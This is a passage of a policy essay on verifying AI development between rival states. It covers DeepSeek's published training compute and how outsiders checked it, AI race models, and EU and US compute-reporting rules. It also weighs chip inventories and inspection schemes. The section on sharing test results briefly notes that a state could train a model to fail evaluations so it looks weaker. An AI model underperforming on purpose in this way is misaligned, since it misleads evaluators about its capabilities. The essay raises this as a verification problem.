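Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raises a more basic objection. Two governments must both want to bargain before they can argue about inspectors, and each may hold back for fear that if it seems eager, the other will demand concessions on other issues. Russia's political conditions for returning to New START fit this pattern better than they fit a fear of inspection. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states always reach a deal if one is possible and share the savings, and each knows what the other stands to gain. Real governments often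 do not know this, and may let an agreement fail while they try to find out.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Its monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never wrongly indicates it. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, though they expect the main results to hold if the rate is modest. For nuclear tests, the rate may not have been modest. Each of a hundred unexplained tremors a year could have led to an accusation, and the reason for wanting inspectors was to tell the earthquakes from the explosions.

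### Two small tremors in 2020

In February 2026, two senior State Department officials made an accusation of this kind. They said China had secretly conducted a nuclear test and muffled it by "decoupling", which usually means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. They said a station of the International Monitoring System had recorded the signal. That network was set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would also ban underground tests. The United States and China have signed the treaty, but it has not entered into force.

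Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, confirmed in a statement of 17 February that the system had detected two very small events on 22 June 2020, 12 seconds apart and more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site at Lop Nur. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. He said the data alone did not allow a confident judgement about their cause. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reproduces part of the statement. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only after it enters into force.

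The limit of 500 tonnes is about a tenth of the five kilotons that the Geneva scientists had in mind for underground tests in 1958. Six decades of better instruments have narrowed the dispute to smaller explosions. Governments and experts still disagree about what a country could learn from a test that small, and so about whether the remaining gap matters, much as Gallagher would expect.

True or not, the accusation of Chinese testing could help justify President Trump's October 2025 threat to resume American tests "on an equal basis". Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, said that new American tests were technically unnecessary and would lead other nuclear powers to test as well. He proposed that Washington open technical talks with China and Russia on voluntary measures to detect very small explosions. Such measures would not have to wait for the treaty, but they would need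 the consent of the countries under suspicion.

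## DeepSeek's published training cost: a declaration that alarmed

The AI disclosure that has most affected opinion of a rival came from a company, and no agreement required it. In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes how it built its language model V3 and states how much computing the final training run used. This was in effect a compute declaration, though DeepSeek probably did not think of it as one. The figure was low and probably true, and within weeks it had alarmed investors and politicians in the United States.

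### What DeepSeek declared and what it left out

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia, the American chip designer, made the H800 for the Chinese market after export rules of October 2022 barred it from selling its stronger A100 and H100 there. DeepSeek counted its computing in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and assumed a rental price of $2 for each:

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
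|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total comes to about 57 days' work for the 2,048 chips.

Just below the total, DeepSeek wrote that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Those experiments included testing the training method on a model about the size of V3's predecessor, V2, using roughly a trillion tokens (the word fragments on which a language model trains). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later company paper by Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), gives figures for computation per token which imply that one such trial took about 4% as much computation as V3's main training. A price per chip-hour also leaves out the researchers' salaries and is a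 poor guide to what the company had spent on chips.

### Checking the figure from outside

Anyone with the technical report and a calculator can test whether the declared chip-hours are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. The check then has three steps:

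1. The run needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP.
2. The declared 2.788 million chip-hours are about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds.
3. Each chip therefore performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

The H800's theoretical peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek was claiming to have reached roughly a third of it. That is believable, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can in theory process twice as fast.

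Other evidence fits DeepSeek's declaration. Zhao and colleagues reported that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had declared for the main stage. Both numbers came from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows mainly that the company was consistent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a more independent check. It applied general formulas for training compute to V3 and arrived at about 2.5 million chip-hours.

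The check would catch a gross lie. If DeepSeek had claimed 280,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to work faster than its 8-bit peak. A claim of 1.4 million would have been much harder to reject. It implies two thirds of the 16-bit peak, which is impressive but possible for a team using 8-bit arithmetic. The check also relies on the company's word for the number of tokens, although outsiders could count the parameters because DeepSeek released the model.

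Even a perfect check of this run would not reveal anything about other runs or other chips. The same 2,048 chips could do six such runs in a year. The 2.788 million chip-hours could also be six days' work for 20,000 chips, so the figure sets no upper limit on how many chips DeepSeek owned. In an inspector's terms, the declaration was probably correct, but nobody could tell whether it was complete, and DeepSeek had never claimed that it was.

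### January 2025

The alarm came a month after the technical report. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors doubted that AI companies would keep buying so many chips if a good model needed so few. Nvidia praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement". In Washington the worry was about losing to China, and President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry.

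The investors thought American companies might be spending too much on AI, while the politicians wanted them to compete harder.

The figure also lost its qualifications as it spread. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the release, repeated that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. A market analysis reproduced in *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on how language models write long texts, gave the $5.58 million as the training cost of R1, a different model. It also compared the figure with others' "development investment", although DeepSeek had expressly excluded development costs from it.

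People usually compared DeepSeek's figure with one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. OpenAI has never published a breakdown, so outsiders don't know whether Altman was counting the same expenses as DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's apparent twentyfold advantage may therefore have come from comparing a single training run with a whole project.

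### The argument over DeepSeek's chips

American companies and officials soon questioned whether DeepSeek's account was complete. In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100 chips, obtained after the export controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published conclusive evidence, and both could be partly right, because a company can train one model on legal chips and keep restricted ones elsewhere.

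DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*, described how the company had trained R1, and it put the cost at $294,000. The detailed account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows where this number came from. The company used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours to train a preliminary version and for another 80 hours to train R1 itself, and spent 5,000 chip-hours preparing data:

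512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, training R1 cost about $294,000. That figure covers only the training DeepSeek added to its earlier model, V3, which had already taken 19 times as many chip-hours. Estimates of the full cost of the V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

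According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, and said it had used them to prepare experiments on a smaller model. Reuters had already reported that DeepSeek ran an A100 cluster, which attracted talented researchers to the company. The acknowledgement confirmed that the first report had not disclosed all the company's chips, but DeepSeek still did not say how many it had.

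Another detail suggests that the export controls did constrain DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues described a network design that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but wrote that the company had deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". This is not strong evidence, because a company suspected of using smuggled chips has an obvious reason to say it has few.

### Why one number supported opposite conclusions

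The AI a country can build depends on how many chips it has and how well it uses them. DeepSeek's figure, combined with V3's good test results, showed that at least one Chinese company used its chips very well. It did not show how many chips China had, so readers relied on what they already believed about that.

An American planner might have guessed that V3 took 10 units of computing and that DeepSeek's next big run would take 100, and then learned that V3 took only 1. If she still expects the next run to take 100, she has to prepare for a model that she would previously have expected from 1,000 units, so China looks ten times more dangerous. But the declared figure is also compatible with the company having made do with 1 unit because it had few chips. If she concludes that, she could cut her estimate for the next run to 10, and her forecast of the next model would be the same as before.

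The same ambiguity affected the debate on export controls. The controls seemed to have failed if DeepSeek nearly matched the leaders with weaker chips, but they seemed to be working if it had been confined to 2,048 of them, and American companies with far more chips could copy its published methods and pull ahead. Others suspected that DeepSeek had hidden H100s, which would mean the controls needed better enforcement.

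DeepSeek had reason to give a low figure, which advertised its skill and helped deflect questions about forbidden chips, but these motives don't resolve the ambiguity. The figure is credible because of the arithmetic, which covers only a single run. To choose between the planner's two forecasts, someone would have needed a believable count of all the company's chips.

### How accurate news can make a race more dangerous

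Khrushchev's false claims helped to create the missile gap, and it seems natural to expect that true information would calm a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that it can do the opposite. In their mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
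- Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

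When two teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead decides everything. Call the lead Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can catch up only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is then what its victory would be worth. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gives up as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the laggard, so it sets its safety level s at Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, or at 1 if the lead is large enough. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.9 allows 90% safety, but a lead of 0.2 allows only 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. News that a rival is closer than expected is therefore dangerous even though it is true, and that is the news many Americans took from DeepSeek. News of a wide lead reduces the danger.

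Averaging over all the leads that might occur, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

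A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team assumes it will probably win and can be careful, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are closely matched. The fourth row is an exception because the teams there are less hostile, and openness makes them safer.

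The weakest assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for it. Two states compete, and the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

Here e is the constant 2.718, d is the first state's lead in score, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a lead produces victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when it is 5, and 98% when it is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

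Whether openness helps now depends on m. In a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, a small cut in safety can turn defeat into near-certain victory, so public knowledge that the contest is close is the most dangerous condition. In a less decisive race, cutting safety gains little, and close rivals soon stop doing it. The main danger then comes from weak states that do not know how strong their rival is. With openness, states that are far behind can see that taking risks with safety is pointless. In one worked example with high enmity, openness switches between helpful and harmful at an m of about 6.

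Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. Openness would therefore do the most good early, and could do harm once both sides think the finish is close. DeepSeek's report may have made the race look less decisive, because a company that comes close to the leaders with 2,048 chips makes a lead in chips seem less certain to bring victory.

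Their historical evidence is mixed. They cite Sputnik as a case in which a close rival's public demonstration set off a race, and the United States did speed up its own satellite project after the launch. They also suggest that honest Soviet figures might have prevented the missile race of the 1950s and 1960s, but that is doubtful because the United States built most of its missiles after learning the truth.

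The two models share other assumptions that fit AI imperfectly. Both assume that a disaster harms everyone equally and that each side's capability and resources are fixed. Because resources are fixed, the models leave out how much more to spend, which is what people argued about in January 2025. Both also assume that states cannot choose what to reveal and cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information can help where agreements are possible, because each state can make its own restraint depend on what the other does. The models are therefore better warnings about disclosure during an unrestrained race than under a treaty.

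Theorists also disagree about whether a close race is always more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that may deploy a risky technology before they know how to control it. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. On that account, learning that they are close might make bitter rivals safer.

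### How far apart the two countries are in 2026

Published estimates of the American lead still vary widely. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index in April, put the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% and described the gap as largely closed. But a small percentage difference can still mean a long delay if both models are near the top of the scale.

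The research organisation Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. It combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the dates on which models reached similar scores. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

A related figure shows how much depends on the method. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the same index, according to Epoch AI. This is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because not every open model is Chinese. But the leading score has been rising by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI also reports, and at that rate 8 points should take

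8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The same models are therefore four or seven months behind, depending on whether one compares release dates or converts points into time.

The gap between Chinese and American models is hard to measure partly because companies release models in jumps. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a new model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. If a Chinese model scores 150 in June, and American models scored 148 in January and 153 in March, the Chinese model is five months behind the first and three behind the second. He prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the gap between the lines. No method can include models that a company has finished but not released.

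These differences matter to a government deciding whether to pause. Epoch's range for the years since 2023 includes leads of both four and 14 months. If the rival kept going at the same speed, a six-month pause would eliminate a four-month lead but only reduce a 14-month lead to eight months.

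## Compute declarations and training-run notifications in law and in proposals

DeepSeek's disclosures about V3 were voluntary. Since 2023, several governments have required AI developers to report on their largest models. These reports resemble the declarations and notifications used in arms control, but companies send them to regulators, and no rival government receives them. Plans for states to exchange such information directly are still mostly research proposals.

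### What developers have to tell regulators

The main rules apply to models whose training used more than a certain number of operations, counted in FLOP:

| Rule | Threshold | What the regulator receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | training compute, within two weeks (European Commission) | a list of the models and a summary of each one's training content |
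| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ | current and planned training, security measures and test results (Commerce Department) | nothing |
| California | 10²⁶ | risk summaries every three months, serious incidents within 15 days (Office of Emergency Services) | a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | identity and owners in advance, serious incidents within 72 hours (Department of Financial Services) | the same as in California |

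The EU's AI Act has the rule closest to a compute declaration. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, because they must already have planned and reserved the chips by then. A notification may therefore arrive before training begins.

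The developer reports the total to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at it. One method the Commission accepts is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is their peak speed and U is the fraction of that speed they achieve. A company that used 20,000 chips for 60 days, with a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 40% utilisation, would report 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate may be off by 30%. A developer that honestly expects to use 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore end up slightly above the threshold, so it has to keep watching the total as training proceeds.

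Under the guidelines, developers also count later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data, even data they threw away. They may leave out exploratory experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learned. The resulting number, like DeepSeek's figure, therefore covers one model and leaves out much of the research behind it.

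Outsiders can estimate that training V3, the model that alarmed Washington, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. V3 would therefore not have required a notification based on its compute alone, although the Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is capable enough. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

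Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Later that month, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

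The American order covered more of what a rival would want to know. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that were training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planning to, to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their security measures and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips like DeepSeek's running at their 16-bit peak. Of these rules, this came closest to a chip inventory. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

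The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mainly about risk. It requires developers that have trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent of outside testers' involvement. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This summary could be the most revealing of these documents, since it may cover systems that nobody outside the company can test. The law exempts it from public records requests and requires the office to limit access even among its own staff. None of these provisions requires a developer to state how much computing it used or to announce a training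 run.

New York's Governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The frameworks and model reports it requires are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Legislators dropped an earlier test that would have limited the act to models whose computing cost more than $100 million, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. New York also requires a filing before a large developer builds or deploys a model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes this filing as a statement of who the company is and who owns it, rather than advance notice of a training run. A new state office can write further rules and might one day require more information.

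### What a rival can learn from them

A planner in Beijing could learn from the published reports how American companies judge the risks of models they have released. *Article 52* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep an up-to-date list of models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, so the planner could also see which models the EU puts in that category. Neither source would show how many chips a company has or what it is training now. The AI Act also exempts systems built only for military or national security purposes, which a rival would worry about most.

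American and Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe have to report to the European Commission on the same terms, so it may come to hold comparable compute figures from both countries. But it collects these figures to regulate the European market, and it has to respect business secrets. Companies that sell nothing in Europe do not have to report.

Even if regulators passed the reports on, a rival government might not believe them. A developer has reason to be truthful with the Commission, which can demand documents and impose fines. But a foreign government would also have to trust the regulator, and might reasonably suspect an American or Chinese agency of leaving something out.

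### Lists, notices and test results between states

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe what rival states could ask of each other. They assume that governments are closely involved in AI development, that at least one may use the full resources of a state to cheat, and that leaders still badly want an agreement. Much of the report is about detecting cheating, but it begins with information that states would have to supply themselves.

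Each state would first declare its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors could visit the data centres to count them, but finding undeclared chips is a separate and harder task. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips and partly because many separate sites can share one training run. Several sites with 5,000 chips each might work together, so the inventory could not safely leave out small sites. It would also need regular updates as chips arrived, moved or wore out, as the START database did for missiles.

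A notice of a large training run would give its planned size, start date and expected length. European law already assumes that developers know these things in advance. Between rivals, the main benefit would be to prevent surprise, because a powerful new model is less alarming if its developer announced the run months earlier. Near the end of a close race, though, the notice might do harm, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts.

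Such a notice would be harder to check than notice of a military exercise, because a data centre training a model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone could distinguish the two if a state tried to disguise the difference. They suggest that data centres keep a register of what their chips do, a practice they call "compute accounting". An outsider who trusted most of the entries could work out how much computing capacity was left for hidden work.

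Sharing test results would help show how advanced a rival's AI is. A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab listed sharing evaluations among confidence-building measures for AI. But it is hard to know which model was tested, so a state that wanted to look weak could submit last year's model. It could also train a current one to fail. Scher and Thiergart propose running the tests in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and reveals the model to neither. The same method could show that the tested model is the one in use. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state, and that the tests are still crude.

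Test results could also reveal things a state has good reason to keep secret. A high score on breaking into computer networks might deter a rival or frighten it, and the details of the test could show the rival which weaknesses to repair. States would probably find it easier to exchange results on dangers they both fear, such as AI helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

### What a believed chip count rules out

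An inventory is useful to a rival because training takes time. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the 16-bit peak of DeepSeek's chips. In one day it performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days. The time it takes depends on how many chips work on it:

| Chips | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
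|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | about 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A planner who believes that a rival has had 50,000 such chips since the start of the year can conclude after 180 days that the rival has not trained a model with 10²⁷ operations. The chips could have performed at most about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, even if they did nothing else. If she had instead worked from a worst-case estimate of 500,000 chips, she would have had to allow for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. If she believes the rival's chip inventory, she does not have to fear such a run, and the rival does not have to disclose anything about its models.

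A cautious planner would assume that the chips run faster. At their full 16-bit peak, 100,000 chips could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in 12 days instead of 29, and with the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek mostly used, the theoretical minimum is about six days. An inventory would therefore have to state what kinds of chip a country has and when it got them. It would also have to cover chips its companies rent abroad.

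The same arithmetic shows what a register of chip use would add. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days a year, enough for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a rival accepts that 80% of those chip-days went to other work, the remaining 730,000 allow a run of only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rival accepts only 20%, enough chip-days remain for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Why compute is an imperfect sign of capability

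These ceilings apply to compute, but a rival cares about what the resulting model can do. In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability and defends it mainly as the most practical measure available. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that many models probably exceed the European threshold, while DeepSeek reached the frontier with less compute.

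Developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take an eighth as much in two years:

10²⁶ / 2^(24/8) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

On 10,000 chips, the run would take 36 days instead of 289. An inventory could stay accurate over those two years but provide much less reassurance.

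Models also improve after their main training run. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with roughly a nineteenth of the computing V3 had needed. The European and Californian thresholds count such further training, but not the gains from giving a finished model better software tools or letting it work longer on each problem. A smaller model can also learn from a larger one's answers, and the European rules leave the larger model's training out of the smaller one's total. The smaller model could therefore stay under the threshold while gaining some of the ability of a model well above it.

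Training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still the more capable model. According to Epoch, OpenAI could gain more at that point by giving a smaller model extra reasoning training than by building another very large model. A foreign planner who knew only the two compute totals would have ranked the models' capabilities in the wrong order and might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

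A chip count is still useful. The planner in the earlier example could assume that her rival's methods might be three times as efficient as her own. The ceiling of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then correspond to about 9.3 × 10²⁶ with her methods, which is still below 10²⁷. If she allowed for a factor of ten, the ceiling would no longer rule out a model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP with her methods. How much a chip count can reassure her therefore depends on how well she estimates the rival's efficiency, which many Americans misjudged in DeepSeek's case. Published research helps with that estimate because it shows what a skilled team can already do, but it leaves out methods that companies keep secret.

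### What anyone can already see from orbit

Some of the information in an inventory is already public. Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its analysts look especially at cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They estimate how much power a site can use from the size and number of its cooling units, then estimate how many chips that power could run.

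A site that can supply 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. That figure is typical for the generation of chips that DeepSeek used. If the power estimate is 20% too high, so is the chip count. A mistake about the type of chip can matter more, because newer chips use more power each but do much more computation with it.

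Repeated overhead images show how fast a site is growing, often months before it opens, and so give some warning of larger training runs. They do not show whether the halls are full, which company is using them, or whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. The method works best for giant new buildings in countries where permits and company plans are public, and less well for chips scattered among older data centres. A government that expects to be watched can also build in ways that reveal less.

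For a well-documented site, an official declaration would mainly add the type of chip and how the owner uses it. An American company that has already announced a huge data centre reveals little by confirming its size. A country whose chips are spread across many smaller or less visible sites would reveal much more. By Lindley's reasoning, its declaration would also do more to correct a rival's mistakes, so the disclosure most useful to one side may be the most damaging to the other.

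### The leader's secrets and the laggard's

A state that leads in computing has some reason to publish its chip count. The figure is impressive, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a rival that knows it is far behind has less reason to gamble on safety. But the rival might respond by building or buying more chips. The leader will probably guard its methods and unreleased models more closely than its chip count, because a laggard could copy the methods and would learn from the models' test results what is possible.

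For a laggard, the chip count is the sensitive part, because the leader could use it to judge how long its advantage is likely to last and whether export controls are working. If some of the chips were obtained in breach of those controls, declaring them would also mean admitting the breach. The laggard may be more willing to publish its methods, as DeepSeek did with V3.

The leader therefore gives up little by offering a chip-for-chip exchange, and can blame the laggard for refusing. Eisenhower's critics suspected him of doing the same with Open Skies. A laggard that agreed would probably want something in return that the leader finds harder to give, such as easier access to advanced chips or early notice of the leader's largest runs.

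## Inspection designed to catch a forbidden training run

A planner who believes her rival's chip inventory can calculate the most training the rival could have done. To enforce a limit, inspectors would also have to check that the inventory was complete and find out what the chips had been used for.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless it declared the run in advance and let the other side monitor it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses almost the same rule as a test case. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, chose a rule that gives warning of large runs without forbidding them. He thinks states are most likely to accept it when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A state that expected to keep its lead permanently would have little reason to let its rival monitor its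 training runs.

An inspector would need to find out whether the country has unlisted chips and what its listed chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats these as separate tasks because a cheat has to get past only one of them. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 30% of those on hidden chips, a sensible cheat would use hidden chips, and the whole system would be only about 30% effective. A cheat might also split a run between declared and hidden chips so that neither part is large enough to notice. To allow for this, the paper proposes setting the threshold for each part at half the overall limit.

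### Chips that appear on no list

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs or data centres, grouped by whose cooperation they need:

| Methods | Cooperation needed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records, financial records | none | miss well-hidden or scattered sites, and reveal little about the software |
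| inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | the suspected state has to let inspectors in | intrusive, and the state can refuse |
| chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses | chipmakers have to change their designs | need more research, and chips already sold lack these features |

States could use satellites and trade records without any treaty. A country would look suspicious, for example, if it imported far more chips than its declared sites could hold. But customs records help little if the country makes its own chips, and satellites can miss chips that are scattered.

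Like Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues would therefore track the chips. Inspectors would check random samples at every stage from the factory to the scrapyard. The factory checks would resemble those American inspectors once made at the gate of the missile plant at Votkinsk. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a chip factory's maximum output from its floor area and the number of machines that print circuits. The owners would have to let foreigners into plants whose methods are among the most closely guarded in industry.

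After delivery, inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if states allowed the visits. As an alternative, they suggest checking each chip's rough location remotely. Servers in known places would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. If the reply reached a server within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, because no signal travels faster than light. This method would require no visits and reveal only the chip's general location, but a state that extracted the key could fake the reply. Chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a rival could rely on it.

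Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If inspectors traced 95% of a stock that size, 200,000 would be missing. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. This exaggerates the danger, since many of the missing chips would be slow, broken or held by people who had nothing to do with either government. But even a quite accurate count can miss enough chips for a forbidden run.

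### What the listed chips are doing

Finding the chips is only half of the task. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. They believe that each could in principle be used to check the whole rule, including the search for hidden chips:

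| Layer | Evidence | Access needed | Secrets at risk | Not yet solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | signed logs of what each chip ran | approved software on every chip | models, code and data, if the security fails | making chips that withstand a hostile state |
| Network taps | samples of the data passing between chips | devices on the data centre's cables | the sampled data | working out from samples what the chips did |
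| Power and other sensors, with re-running | electricity use, and whether samples of work give the same result twice | sensors on site and a guarded cluster for re-running | work patterns and the sampled work | converting power into computation; spotting forged records |
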